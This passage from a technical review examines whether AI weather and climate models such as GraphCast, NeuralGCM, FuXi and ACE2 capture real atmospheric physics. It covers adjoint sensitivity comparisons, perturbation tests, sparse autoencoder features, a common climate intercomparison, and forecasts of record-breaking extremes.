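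At wavelengths of 4,000 kilometres and more, the spread grew realistically in all four models. At 400 kilometres, NeuralGCM started with less than a tenth of the physical ensemble's spread and never reached the ensemble's level. Chen and colleagues conclude that the AI models fail to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors, but their data support this mainly for NeuralGCM. The other three models started with about as much small-scale spread as the physical ensemble, in which that spread had already reached its limit. The experiment therefore could not show whether these three would amplify a much smaller error.

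The team also examined the energy cascade. Large-scale air flow behaves roughly like two-dimensional turbulence, in which energy tends to move from small scales to large ones. Over four and a half days, the physical ensemble lost energy at short wavelengths and gained it at the longest ones. NeuralGCM showed a similar pattern. In FourCastNet 3, energy at wavelengths below 400 kilometres hardly changed overall, and in GenCast and AIFS it increased.

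Yet the three purely learned models had a realistic amount of small-scale energy, and NeuralGCM had too little. A forecast can therefore have the right amount of fine detail even when its physics is wrong. Chen and colleagues suspect that some of the extra energy in GenCast and AIFS comes from the random noise these models use to make their forecasts differ, because the noise at each point is independent of the noise at neighbouring points.

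The experiment covered only one starting date. A change in energy at one wavelength also doesn't show that energy moved to or from other wavelengths, because friction removes energy and heating adds it. Calculating the transfer between wavelengths directly would be a stronger test.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, argue that the butterfly effect is missing from AI weather models because of their training data rather than blurring. They trained 12 networks on the Lorenz-96 system, a simple set of equations in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. The networks had the same design and the same squared-error score, but their training data differed in detail. Networks trained on only the slow variables at long intervals forecast well but showed no butterfly effect. When networks were trained on all the variables at short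 intervals, small errors grew rapidly, much as in the butterfly effect, but forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

This is good evidence that squared-error training alone does not remove the effect. The likely reason is that a network without the fast variables can learn their average influence without learning how quickly they amplify errors.

The team also trained models to predict past weather. With ERA5 data, such a model was skilful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days for the forward model. A physical solver fails quickly when run in reverse because friction and mixing destroy information about the earlier state. The backward model can succeed because its training data leave out most of the small, fast motions where this loss is greatest.

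The team also tested a real weather model, Pangu-Weather, whose four published versions take steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. With 24-hour steps, the forecasts were skilful for 9.3 days and small errors grew slowly. With 1-hour steps, small errors grew fast, much as in the physical model, but the forecasts were skilful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is less convincing than the Lorenz experiment. A ten-day forecast takes 240 one-hour steps, and each step adds mistakes, so the loss of skill need not come from more realistic physics. The 1-hour version also produced more variation at the smallest scales than physical limits allow, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that it has the true butterfly effect.

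They consider the missing butterfly effect an advantage for predicting large weather systems several days ahead but a flaw for representing how the atmosphere works. The distinction matters when a weather service wants to know how much its forecasts would improve with better observations. A model without the butterfly effect could produce very accurate forecasts and still greatly exaggerate the benefit of measuring the starting state more precisely.

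## Studies of what weather models respond to and represent

A forecast that passes every physical check can still depend on the wrong features of the starting weather. Researchers look for such faults by calculating what a forecast is sensitive to, changing the weather at the start of a forecast or partway through, and searching for recognisable quantities inside the network.

### Two comparisons with physical adjoints

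For a chosen forecast quantity, the adjoint method calculates

sensitivity to the starting weather = Mᵀ × sensitivity to the final weather

M is a table of how much each value at the end of the forecast changes when each starting value changes slightly, and Mᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. Programming the adjoint of a physical model takes a lot of work, but deep-learning software calculates the same sensitivities for a neural network automatically.

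In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) compared the sensitivities of FourCastNet V2, an AI model built on spherical harmonics, with those of a physical adjoint model. They studied Xynthia, a destructive cyclone that hit western Europe in February 2010. The two sets of sensitivities 36 hours ahead had very similar structures, and both highlighted the same filament of moist air. Changing the starting weather based on either set also had similar effects on the storm.

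Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, got less reassuring results for GraphCast and NeuralGCM. They chose a point in the core of a jet stream on 1 January 2022 and calculated how the temperature there depended on atmospheric conditions six hours earlier. They compared the results with those from the adjoint of MPAS-A, a physical model.

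In MPAS-A, the physical model, the temperature depended on conditions upstream, which makes sense because air moving at 60 metres per second travels about 1,300 kilometres in six hours. GraphCast's sensitivity to wind had a similar upstream pattern with some noise. But GraphCast was sensitive to earlier temperatures only at the target point, and its sensitivity to humidity was about ten times as large as MPAS-A's. NeuralGCM had realistic upstream patterns but also noise at various heights, particularly in temperature.

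When the team changed the wind at the same point and followed the effect forwards, GraphCast still had a strong response at that point six hours later, while MPAS-A had none there. The team had confirmed that the calculated sensitivities matched GraphCast's actual response to small changes, so the fault was in the model's behaviour rather than the calculation.

GraphCast's design may explain the response that stayed in place. The network predicts how the weather will change over six hours and adds that change to the current weather, so a disturbance remains where it is unless the network has learned to remove it. A disturbance at a single point is also unlike anything in its training data.

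The humidity result is harder to interpret. MPAS-A's adjoint leaves out clouds, convection and radiation, so it probably understates how much humidity affects temperature. However, many of GraphCast's largest humidity sensitivities were high in the atmosphere, where there is hardly any water vapour to form clouds. Part of the excess could come from the units. GraphCast scales each input by its usual variation, and humidity varies so little at these heights that a modest response to the scaled input becomes a very large one per kilogram of water.

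The encouraging result for Xynthia and the discouraging ones for GraphCast and NeuralGCM can both be right, because they concern different AI models and different weather, and the comparisons used different physical adjoints. The forecast quantity also matters. Noise at individual grid points partly cancels out in a measure summed over a whole storm, but not in the temperature at one point. A sensitivity map can therefore highlight the right region for a large storm and still be too noisy for data assimilation, where forecasters would use it to correct the starting weather in detail.

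Penny (2026), in *Data Assimilation in the era of the AI revolution*, argues that training a model to predict the average outcome also makes it less sensitive to changes in its input. For example, if a slight change in the wind determines which of two towns a storm hits, an average over the possible outcomes changes much less than a forecast of a single outcome would.

### A comparison on equal terms

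An AI model's sensitivities may differ from a physical model's simply because the two models have different grids or represent different processes. In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using a simulation of a fluid that rises where it is warm and sinks where it is cool. They trained four networks on the simulation and compared the networks' sensitivities with those from the simulation's own adjoint. The forecast quantity was the average temperature in a small region 20 steps ahead.

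| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Average error in sensitivities | Average similarity of patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 2 | 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | about 2 | 0.3 |

The errors are relative to the size of the true sensitivities, so a map of zeros would have an error of 1. Three of the four networks had errors above 1. A similarity of 1 would mean the patterns matched perfectly.

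The Swin Transformer forecast almost as accurately as the best network over these 20 steps, but its sensitivities were no better than those of the least accurate one. The adjoint traced a continuous band of warm fluid back from the target region. The Swin Transformer's map broke this band into patches of opposite sign, with exaggerated values near the target.

Each network's sensitivities accurately predicted how that network would respond to a small change, so they correctly explained networks that had learned the wrong responses. Higgs and colleagues found the same problem with the Lorenz-63 equations, which have far fewer variables. The problem also matters in practice, because the networks with poor sensitivities gave worse estimates of how uncertainty would spread when the team ran many forecasts from slightly different starting states.

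No matched adjoint exists for most real problems. For a network that predicts El Niño, Chen and colleagues checked whether the sensitivities were similar across events, predicted the network's response to larger changes, and agreed with known precursors of El Niño. The network passed, but these checks are much weaker than comparison with a matched adjoint. The Swin Transformer's sensitivities also predicted its responses well, and agreement with known precursors makes sensitivities look plausible, which persuades people too easily.

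### Sensitivity to satellite measurements

GraphDOP, an experimental model from ECMWF, learns from weather observations without any reanalysis or physical model. In *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP*, Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025) calculated how sensitive its 12-hour temperature forecast for Kerguelen, a remote island in the southern Indian Ocean, was to different satellite measurements. The sensitivities were small early in training, but by the end they formed a clear pattern, with the largest values to the west, where the prevailing wind comes from.

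The team also examined forecasts for Ireland on 8 November 2022, when the remains of Hurricane Martin arrived. The pressure forecast for one day ahead depended mostly on water vapour measurements just west of Ireland, where the storm was. The forecasts for two and three days ahead depended on measurements further west, around the low-pressure systems present at the time.

GraphDOP's design limits how far information can travel in each layer, so its sensitivities would be fairly local whatever it learned. But the design does not appear to favour west over east, so that pattern probably comes from the observations. A simple rule that weather arrives from the west could explain the Kerguelen result, though it is a poorer explanation for sensitivities that cluster around particular storms. Laloyaux and colleagues call their physical interpretation of the Martin case arguably speculative.

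These sensitivities provide what O'Loughlin and colleagues call statistical understanding, but they rarely show which part of the network produces them. NeuralGCM is a partial exception because its solver and learned parts are separate. Tian and colleagues suspect that the noise comes from the learned part, and developers could test this by calculating each part's sensitivities separately.

### Disturbances added to the weather

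Researchers can also make a large change to the starting weather and run the forecast, as Hakim and Masanam did with Pangu-Weather in 2024. They started from average conditions so that any weather that developed would come from the disturbance they added. Steady heating in the tropics produced the wind pattern that theory predicts, and a disturbance on the jet stream grew into a cyclone with fronts. When they changed only the height of a pressure surface, winds developed to balance it within about six hours. A low in the subtropics became a hurricane if it was strong enough at the start, but not if they removed all the moisture from the air.

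The hurricane experiment is particularly convincing because it includes a case with dry air, where the storm should not develop. A model that had only memorised how subtropical lows tend to evolve might have produced a hurricane there too.

Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, used a physical model to check an AI model's responses. For 12 cyclones in the western North Pacific, they searched for the disturbance x to the starting weather X that would do most to change FuXi's five-day forecast around the storm:

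maximise the size of [ forecast(X + x) − forecast(X) ], with the size of x below a fixed limit

They then added the same disturbances to WRF, a regional physical model. The disturbances grew quickly in both models, and faster than random ones. This is good evidence that FuXi's most sensitive patterns have physical meaning, because the search for them did not involve WRF. WRF might still have faster-growing patterns that FuXi misses. The team left humidity unchanged because AI models still have difficulty with moist processes, so the experiment did not test the variable for which GraphCast's sensitivities looked most suspect.

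These results are compatible with the missing butterfly effect, because the disturbances that FuXi amplified were broad and organised rather than tiny.

*Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) reports a cruder test, in which random noise was added to each variable in the starting weather, with a standard deviation equal to the variable's own. Aurora and SFNO, the design behind FourCastNet V2, tended to remove the noise and continue with realistic weather. Pangu-Weather reduced the noise but settled into unrealistic fields, and GraphCast's error grew exponentially early in the forecast. Noise of this kind is not weather, so removing it indicates stability more than correct physics. But the difference between SFNO and GraphCast may be another reason FourCastNet V2 had cleaner sensitivities for Xynthia.

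### Perfect temperatures and winds

If someone corrects only the temperatures in a bad forecast, the other variables should gradually become correct too, because physical laws link them to temperature. Correct temperatures give each layer of air the correct thickness, which improves the heights of the pressure surfaces, then the pressure gradients, and finally the winds. In 1969 Charney and co-workers showed that a physical model could recover winds from temperatures in this way.

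Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, repeated the idea with four AI models. They started 60-day forecasts on 1 February 2023 and let them run freely for 30 days, until they had lost track of the actual weather. From then on, they replaced either the temperatures or the winds every six hours with values from a reanalysis. They scored each of the other variables by

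score = 100 × (error without replacement − error with replacement) / error without replacement

A negative score means correcting one variable made another worse. The scores in the table are for the 500-hectopascal level, about halfway up the atmosphere by mass.

| Model | Temperature corrected: height, four latitudes | Temperature corrected: wind at 2°N | Temperature corrected: wind at 60°N | Wind corrected: temperature near the equator | Wind corrected: temperature at 40°N |
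|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 66 to 82 | 52 | 33 | about 54 | 74 to 88 |
| Prithvi WxC | 41 to 68 | 31 | 44 to 52 | 25 | 83 |
| FourCastNet V2 | 19 to 40 | 6 | 26 | about 32 | about 71 |
| GraphCast | −162 to 5 | −9 | 15 | −41 | 69 |

Averaged over every pair of variables and all heights, Prithvi WxC scored 52, Aurora 46, FourCastNet V2 43 and GraphCast 21.

A model can get a low positive score without recovering any of the actual winds. After a month, a realistic forecast and the actual weather are unrelated. If each varies around the seasonal average with variance s², their difference has a variance of 2s² and a typical size of 1.41s. A forecast of the seasonal average everywhere would have a typical error of only s, which is 29 per cent lower, so a model could score 29 just by forecasting that average. It could score even more if its free forecast had drifted into an unrealistic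 climate and the corrections stopped the drift. The scores of 50 or more are much better evidence that a model recovered the actual weather than FourCastNet V2's 6 and 26 for wind.

GraphCast's results are the most troubling. Giving it correct temperatures made its heights less accurate at three of the four latitudes, although hydrostatic balance is one of the simplest relationships in the atmosphere. Replacing temperatures at all 37 levels drove the wind near the South Pole to 1,895 metres per second, more than five times the speed of sound. Leaving the top 11 levels alone prevented this, and the table uses that version. GraphCast's free forecast was also deteriorating by day 40, so its failure may apply more to very long forecasts than to the ten-day forecasts it was designed for.

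Correcting the temperature and wind together also tested the models, because more correct information should not make a forecast worse. Compared with the better of the two separate corrections, the combined correction raised the height score by 12 points for FourCastNet V2 and 5 for Prithvi WxC, but lowered it by 7 for Aurora and 28 for GraphCast. Even Aurora, which responded well to each correction separately, did not always combine them as a physical model should.

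In one case, involving Prithvi WxC, the team could suggest why correcting the winds improved the heights more than correcting the temperatures did. Temperature determines only the thickness of each layer, so the heights also depend on surface pressure. Correcting the winds reduced the surface pressure error by 87 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for correcting the temperatures.

The tropical results are surprising because winds near the equator are not close to geostrophic balance. Charney and co-workers could recover these winds only when temperature errors were below about 0.25 °C. When Diggikar and colleagues added errors of 0.7 to 2 °C, Prithvi WxC's wind scores fell by about 5 points or less at each latitude. They interpret their tropical results as confirming Charney's view that temperatures determine winds at all latitudes. The AI models may instead use statistical regularities,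 such as the usual winds during El Niño or La Niña, which a month of temperatures would reveal. The experiment used only one starting date, so small differences between the models may be due to chance.

Replacing the temperatures resembles the swap that climate modellers used to trace the error in ocean heat transport to clouds. But GraphCast has no separate part for temperature, as a climate model does for clouds. Although the experiment located a broken link between two variables, which is more specific than a poor forecast score, a developer still wouldn't know which part of the network to change.

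### Looking inside GraphCast

GraphCast represents the atmosphere on a mesh of 40,962 points. At each of its 16 processing layers, every point has a list of 512 numbers, called channels or neurons. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, Tempest, Bevlich and Craig (2026) looked for combinations of channels that vary together in a smaller version of the model. One combination followed low-pressure troughs in the middle latitudes, and another followed humidity in the tropics. Several channels contributed strongly to both, so a single channel need not correspond to a single physical quantity. The researchers present these matches as hypotheses for further testing.

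A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate such mixtures. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, applied one to GraphCast's eighth layer:

1. They ran GraphCast on weather from 1979 to 2019 and recorded the 512 numbers at every mesh point.
2. The autoencoder converted each list of 512 numbers into 4,096 scores.
3. It kept the 32 highest scores and set the others to zero.
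4. It multiplied each remaining score by a fixed pattern of 512 numbers and added up the results.
5. Training adjusted the conversion and the patterns so that the total came as close as possible to the original list.

The result is an approximation

original list ≈ constant + score 1 × pattern 1 + score 2 × pattern 2 + ...

with at most 32 terms that are not zero. Each pattern is a feature, and its score is the feature's activation. Because the autoencoder can use so few features at once, researchers hope that each will represent something specific. Training does not name the features. People do this afterwards by comparing the activations with known weather.

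To find a tropical cyclone feature, MacMillan and Ouellette compared every feature with maps on which people had marked cyclones. They scored each match with F1, which combines the share of cyclone points a feature detects with the share of its detections that are correct. Feature 3243 had the best score, 0.48 out of 1, while the best single neuron scored 0.01. Only about one mesh point in 10,000 was inside a cyclone, so 0.48 is far better than chance, but the feature still made many mistakes.

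Other features seemed to follow rainfall, deserts in the morning, and sea ice extent. GraphCast receives no sea ice data, so the researchers suggest that it infers the ice from other variables. But sea ice has a strong yearly cycle, as do many other polar quantities. The researchers note that they have shown only a correlation.

They also trained an autoencoder on a version of GraphCast with random weights, which had learned nothing about weather. Its features still had daily and yearly cycles because the input data have them, so such cycles alone are not evidence of learned physics. The most active features mostly marked particular regions, while those of the trained model looked much more like weather. Even in the trained model, some features followed the layout of GraphCast's mesh and had little to do with the weather.

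### Making Hurricane Ida stronger

A feature that is active in hurricanes might be a by-product that the rest of the network does not use. To test this, MacMillan and Ouellette changed feature 3243 during a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida, starting on 28 August 2021. At every six-hour step, they multiplied its activation by a number between 0.5 and 1.5 and ran the remaining layers. They kept the part of the original list that the autoencoder had not reproduced, so the autoencoder's errors did not affect the forecast.

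Raising the activations strengthened the hurricane and lowering them weakened it, while its track stayed roughly the same. The largest increase made the storm grow without limit. The other cyclones tested responded similarly.

They then checked whether the altered storms were physically consistent. Around the centre of a hurricane, the pressure force should nearly balance the forces due to the curved path of the air and the Earth's rotation:

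g × slope of the pressure surface = v² / r + f × v

Here v is the speed of the circling wind, r is the distance from the centre, f is the strength of the Coriolis effect and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At Ida's latitude, 50 kilometres from the centre, a wind of 50 metres per second requires a slope of 5.4 metres per kilometre. A wind 20 per cent faster, at 60 metres per second, requires a slope of 7.8 metres per kilometre, which is more than 40 per cent steeper.

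The altered storms kept this balance well for moderate changes, which they would not have done if the model had raised wind and pressure gradient by the same percentage. The forecasts also stayed close to hydrostatic balance and nearly conserved mass.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to component-level understanding, because the researchers identified a feature inside the network, changed it and saw a specific effect on the forecast. Reducing the feature's activation weakened the storm, so GraphCast probably uses this feature, or something that overlaps with it, in ordinary forecasts.

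The balance between wind and pressure is weaker evidence about the feature itself, because later layers and time steps may have turned a crude change into a consistent storm, a possibility that MacMillan and Ouellette raise. In that case the feature might be a simple signal for "more rotation here", and what the model has learned about how hurricanes work would be encoded elsewhere in the network. A useful comparison would be to amplify an unrelated feature near the storm by a similar amount. If this also produced a stronger, balanced hurricane, there would be much less reason to call the original feature a "cyclone feature".

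### How well the features describe a cyclone

A cyclone has a position, a strength and a shape, and a feature that follows one may not follow the others. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, tested this on 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. They trained their own autoencoder on the same layer, using the same settings, and measured how well each feature matched:

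- the cyclone's position, by the overlap between the active points and the area of strong winds
- its intensity, by comparing the strongest activation with the largest drop in pressure
- its structure, by the correlation between the activation and the pressure pattern around the storm

The best feature for position had a median F1 score of 0.512, and the next best had 0.203. The best feature's median correlation with the pressure structure was 0.644. Part of this correlation may reflect position, since a feature that is active near the centre, where pressure is low, and inactive further out will partly match the pressure structure.

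The feature that best locates cyclones is a much poorer guide to their intensity. Liu's team scaled the feature's activation and the storm's intensity from 0 to 1 and subtracted one from the other. The median difference was 0.180, so the feature's typical error was at least that large. A feature that never responded would have had an error of 0.252.

The feature's activation can vary within a single storm, as it did during Hurricane Dorian in 2019. It was weak and incomplete while Dorian was developing. At Dorian's peak on 1 September, the F1 score reached 0.846 and the structure correlation 0.794. The activation later faded, although the storm continued.

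To measure how many features share each kind of information, the team calculated

effective number of features = 1 / (p1² + p2² + ...)

where each p is one feature's share of the total match. If four features contributed equally, each p would be 0.25 and the effective number would be 4. The result was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for structure and 703 for intensity. GraphCast may still represent intensity precisely, but this autoencoder does not isolate it in a few features.

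The team then trained four more autoencoders that differed only in their random starting numbers. Across all five, the best position score ranged from 0.345 to 0.512, and its lead over the next feature ranged from 0.027 to 0.308. In one autoencoder, the feature that best matched position matched structure less well than another of the four leading position features. GraphCast was the same for all five, so these differences come from the method rather than the weather model.

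The general arrangement did recur, with several features related to each property and some related to both position and structure. The team also found this arrangement in all 16 layers. It is therefore much safer to say that GraphCast contains information about cyclones in this form than to say that it contains a particular cyclone feature.

In GraphCast's early layers, the leading features matched the cyclone's current position better than its position six hours later. From the eighth layer onwards, they matched the later position better, and the same change occurred for structure from the ninth layer. This fits GraphCast's task of turning the present weather into the weather six hours ahead, and it gives researchers a rough idea of where in the network this happens.

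### What a feature's name leaves open

Liu and colleagues stress that a match between a feature and a cyclone does not show that GraphCast relies on the feature. The Ida experiment provides some evidence that it does, but only for one feature from one autoencoder. Even a feature that the forecast depends on may have a misleading name. For example, a feature that responds to any strong rotation over warm water would be a proxy, like elevation in the crop and conifer example. It would be active in most tropical cyclones, and people would reasonably call it a cyclone feature until they saw it respond to something else.

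Researchers can also name a feature without knowing how the network calculates it or what the later layers do with it. Climate modellers who found the error in the cloud code of the Community Earth System Model could read the faulty lines and correct them. To correct a GraphCast forecast that makes a hurricane too weak, researchers would have to trace which winds, temperatures and humidities activate the cyclone feature, and then follow its effect through the remaining layers. Liu's team trained a separate autoencoder for each layer, so their features cannot yet be linked across layers in this way.

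## Tests outside the conditions seen in training

Weather forecasters who make two ten-day forecasts a day can check a model 730 times a year. Climate modellers have far fewer chances because they care mainly about averages over decades, and the 46 years from 1979 to 2024 are too few for two separate 30-year averages.

Baxter, Pahlavan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Atmospheric Circulation Variability in an AI Emulator*, describe weather forecasting as an initial-value problem and longer-term prediction as a boundary-value problem. A weather forecast depends mainly on the present state of the atmosphere. After a few weeks, chaos has erased most of that information, and only the range of weather that sea temperatures, sunlight and greenhouse gases allow remains predictable. A climate simulation that starts in 1978 will not produce a storm on the right day in 2015, so researchers compare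 its averages, trends and variability with observations.

The hardest case is a climate unlike any in the record. A model could reproduce every average since 1979 and still respond wrongly to a much warmer ocean, so the main reason to trust its prediction may have to be physical. For example, climate scientists expect land to warm more than the sea, and they can explain why. Moist air cools more slowly than dry air as it rises because condensation releases heat. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which strengthens this effect, so the air high above the sea warms more than the surface. Winds spread the extra warmth over the continents. The air near the ground there is drier, so its rate of cooling with height changes less, and the land surface warms nearly as much as the air above it.

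This argument works without a past example of a world 4 °C warmer, but it doesn't give the exact amount of extra warming. Physical models calculate that amount partly with parameterisations tuned to the present climate.

### Eight AI models in a common climate test

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) reports the first results of an intercomparison project for AI climate models. The project follows a test that climate modellers introduced in 1989. Each model receives the observed monthly sea surface temperatures and sea ice from late 1978 to 2024 and simulates the atmosphere above them. Six groups entered eight models and ran each five times. The groups were supposed to train only on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014, so that 2015 to 2024 could serve as an independent test.

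The rules banned carbon dioxide as an input. Its concentration rises steadily, so a network can use it to infer the date and learn when past events such as major El Niños happened. Carbon dioxide would then be a proxy, much like elevation in the crop and conifer example. The models could still learn some effects of greenhouse gases indirectly, because sea temperatures have risen along with them.

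Henn and colleagues compared the models on their average errors, trends, response to El Niño, size of day-to-day variations, and response to a sea 2 °C or 4 °C warmer everywhere. As a reference, they used existing simulations, ending in 2014, from GFDL-CM4, a conventional American model.

Most of the AI models had smaller average errors than GFDL-CM4 and slightly smaller errors in their response to El Niño. However, the errors are differences from ERA5, which gives the AI models an advantage because developers trained them on ERA5, while nobody had directly tuned GFDL-CM4 to it. The AI models' errors tended to be larger in 2015–2024 than in the training period. Most of the AI models underestimated day-to-day variations in everything except rainfall, typically by 2 to 10 per cent, while GFDL-CM4 overestimated many of them.

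The models differed much more on recent warming and on the warmer seas.

| Model | How it works | Warming in 2015–2024 | Response to a warmer sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM (two versions) | Physical solver with learned parts | Closer to ERA5 | Similar to GFDL-CM4, with extra warming over land |
| DLESyM | Learned, in six-hour steps | Closer to ERA5 | Similar to GFDL-CM4, with extra warming over land |
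| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | Learned from daily averages | Closer to ERA5 | Warming, but no extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Learned, in six-hour steps | Underestimated | Too little warming over the sea, cooling over land |
| cBottle-1.3 | Generates separate snapshots from sea temperatures | Underestimated | Too little warming over the sea, cooling over land |
| MD-1.5 | Learned, in monthly steps | Underestimated | Too little warming over the sea, cooling over land |

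Nobody has observed a uniformly warmer sea, so these tests have no known answer. In GFDL-CM4, warming over the oceans was about the same as that of the sea, and warming over land was greater, as physical reasoning suggests. Cooling over the continents when the sea warms by 4 °C is implausible enough to count as a failure.

The three models that underestimated recent warming were also the three that cooled the land. In this case, a test within the historical record was therefore useful for spotting problems outside it. The evidence for a general rule is weak, because there were only eight models and some share most of their design. The two ArchesWeather models also did fairly well on recent warming but missed the extra warming over land. DLESyM had a small advantage on recent warming because its training data included the first 18 months of the test period.

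ACE2.1-ERA5's weak trend probably comes from not being allowed to use carbon dioxide as an input, because a similar version that received it had captured the warming. That version may have learned how carbon dioxide warms the air, or only that later years are warmer, and the historical record is hardly enough to tell which.

Some of the differences may also come from how developers handle sea surface temperature over land, where it has no value. Many fill the gaps with made-up values. DLESyM's developers interpolated between the nearest seas and raised these values too in the warmer tests. The model was therefore given warmer values over land, which makes its extra land warming less convincing than NeuralGCM's. The developers of cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 and the ArchesWeather models used a constant that stayed the same when the sea warmed. This might have made the land look relatively cold, but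 it cannot fully explain why some models cooled the land, because ACE2.1-ERA5 did so without using a constant and the ArchesWeather models did not.

ACE2.1-ERA5's result also shows that some physical constraints guarantee little. The ACE2 design conserves dry air and water, but a model can obey both conservation laws and still predict that a continent will cool.

### ACE2 and NeuralGCM over three decades

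NeuralGCM's physical solver gave it surprisingly little advantage over ACE2 when Baxter and colleagues compared earlier versions of the two models, although NeuralGCM's plausible response to warmer seas might suggest that the solver helped. They ran each model 37 times with observed sea temperatures and compared the atmospheric circulation from 1981 to 2014 with ERA5 and with conventional models.

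| Feature of the circulation | ACE2 | NeuralGCM | Conventional models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves of rainfall along the equator | Mostly realistic, fast waves too weak | Mostly realistic, fast waves too weak | Several waves too weak in the model shown |
| Transport of momentum by storms | Right pattern, too weak | Right pattern, slightly too strong | Right pattern, too weak in the model shown |
| Reversal of high winds over the equator, with a cycle of about 28 months | No regular cycle | No regular cycle | Regular in some models, but too weak |
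| 150-day cycle in the southern westerly winds | No consistent cycle | No consistent cycle | No consistent cycle |

The solver may have helped with the transport of momentum, where NeuralGCM was closest to ERA5, but it did not help with the slow cycles. In most runs, the high-altitude winds over the equator stayed easterly. In eight runs they became westerly, and in two of those they abruptly switched back after about three decades.

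Baxter and colleagues suspect that the training objective is the cause. ACE2 learned to predict the next six hours, and NeuralGCM learned from forecasts of up to five days. The equatorial winds change by up to 40 metres per second between the two phases of the 28-month cycle, but this takes about 14 months, so the change in six hours is only about 0.02 metres per second. A network could fail to capture this change and still get almost the same training score.

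The models also represent the upper atmosphere poorly. ACE2 has a single layer for the stratosphere, and NeuralGCM's training score excludes everything above the 30-hectopascal level. Only retraining with more levels or a longer-term objective would show which problem matters more. Conventional models also simulate these winds poorly, possibly in part because they too have too few levels in the stratosphere, so including the equations of motion is not enough to get the winds right.

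These simulations mostly cover years in the models' training data, so Baxter and colleagues leave open whether the solver helps in a new climate. The AIMIP results don't settle this either, because DLESyM, which has no solver, also responded plausibly to warmer seas.

### Cyclones removed from the training data

Individual events can also fall outside the record. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example of it. To recreate this situation, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained several versions of the AI weather model FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One version got all the data. For another, they removed every sample with a cyclone of Category 3 or above (sustained winds of at least about 50 metres per second). For others,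 they removed these storms from only one ocean basin.

Sun and colleagues then tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023. The version trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast storms stronger than those left in its training data. A version trained without strong storms from just one basin still had some skill there, which suggests it could apply what it had learned from storms in other basins.

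This is encouraging for regional records, but a warmer climate may produce storms stronger than any on record, and data from other regions would contain no examples of them.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested models on real extremes in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than every ERA5 value for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid point and time separately.

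The AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi mostly had smaller errors than ECMWF's high-resolution physical model when tested on all weather. On record-breaking events, the physical model did better at almost every forecast length. The AI models underestimated these events, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the event broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. They think the likely cause is that the AI models contain no physical equations.

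Later work by an overlapping team complicates this conclusion. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that testing forecasts only on record-breaking events that occurred leaves out false alarms. For example, a forecaster who predicted a record every day would never miss one, despite raising many false alarms. The table gives their results for heat records in 2022.

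| Model | Records missed | Predicted records that did not happen | Predicted records per observed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical model | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

The physical model again had the smallest errors on observed records. It did worst at longer forecast lengths on a score that also counts false alarms, although this score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. Biegert and colleagues also assessed separately how much information the forecasts contained and how well calibrated they were. All the models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's contained the least. Zhang's team had also used some measures that count false alarms, and the physical model did best on those, so the ranking isn't just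 a result of ignoring false alarms.

Training on squared error can explain why AI models predict too few records, because it leads them to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record high is 40 °C, and tomorrow has a 20 per cent chance of reaching 41 °C and an 80 per cent chance of reaching 36 °C. A model trained on squared error should predict the average, 37 °C, so it will never predict a record in these conditions. A physical model that produces one possible outcome, with the same odds, will predict a record one time in five.

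It does not explain why their errors on records are larger. On days that reach 41 °C, the average forecast is always 4 °C too low. The physical forecast is exactly right on a fifth of these days and 5 °C too low on the others, so it is also 4 °C too low on average. Its mean squared error is 20, compared with 16 for the average forecast. If both models had equally good information, the physical model would have the larger mean squared error on these days.

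Its smaller errors must have another cause. In 2022, it predicted 1.52 times as many heat records as occurred, which reduces its errors on record-breaking days. But it predicted about the right number of cold and wind records. Its advantage there could come from the reference data, which ECMWF produced with closely related software, or from a real limit of the AI models.

### Newer models

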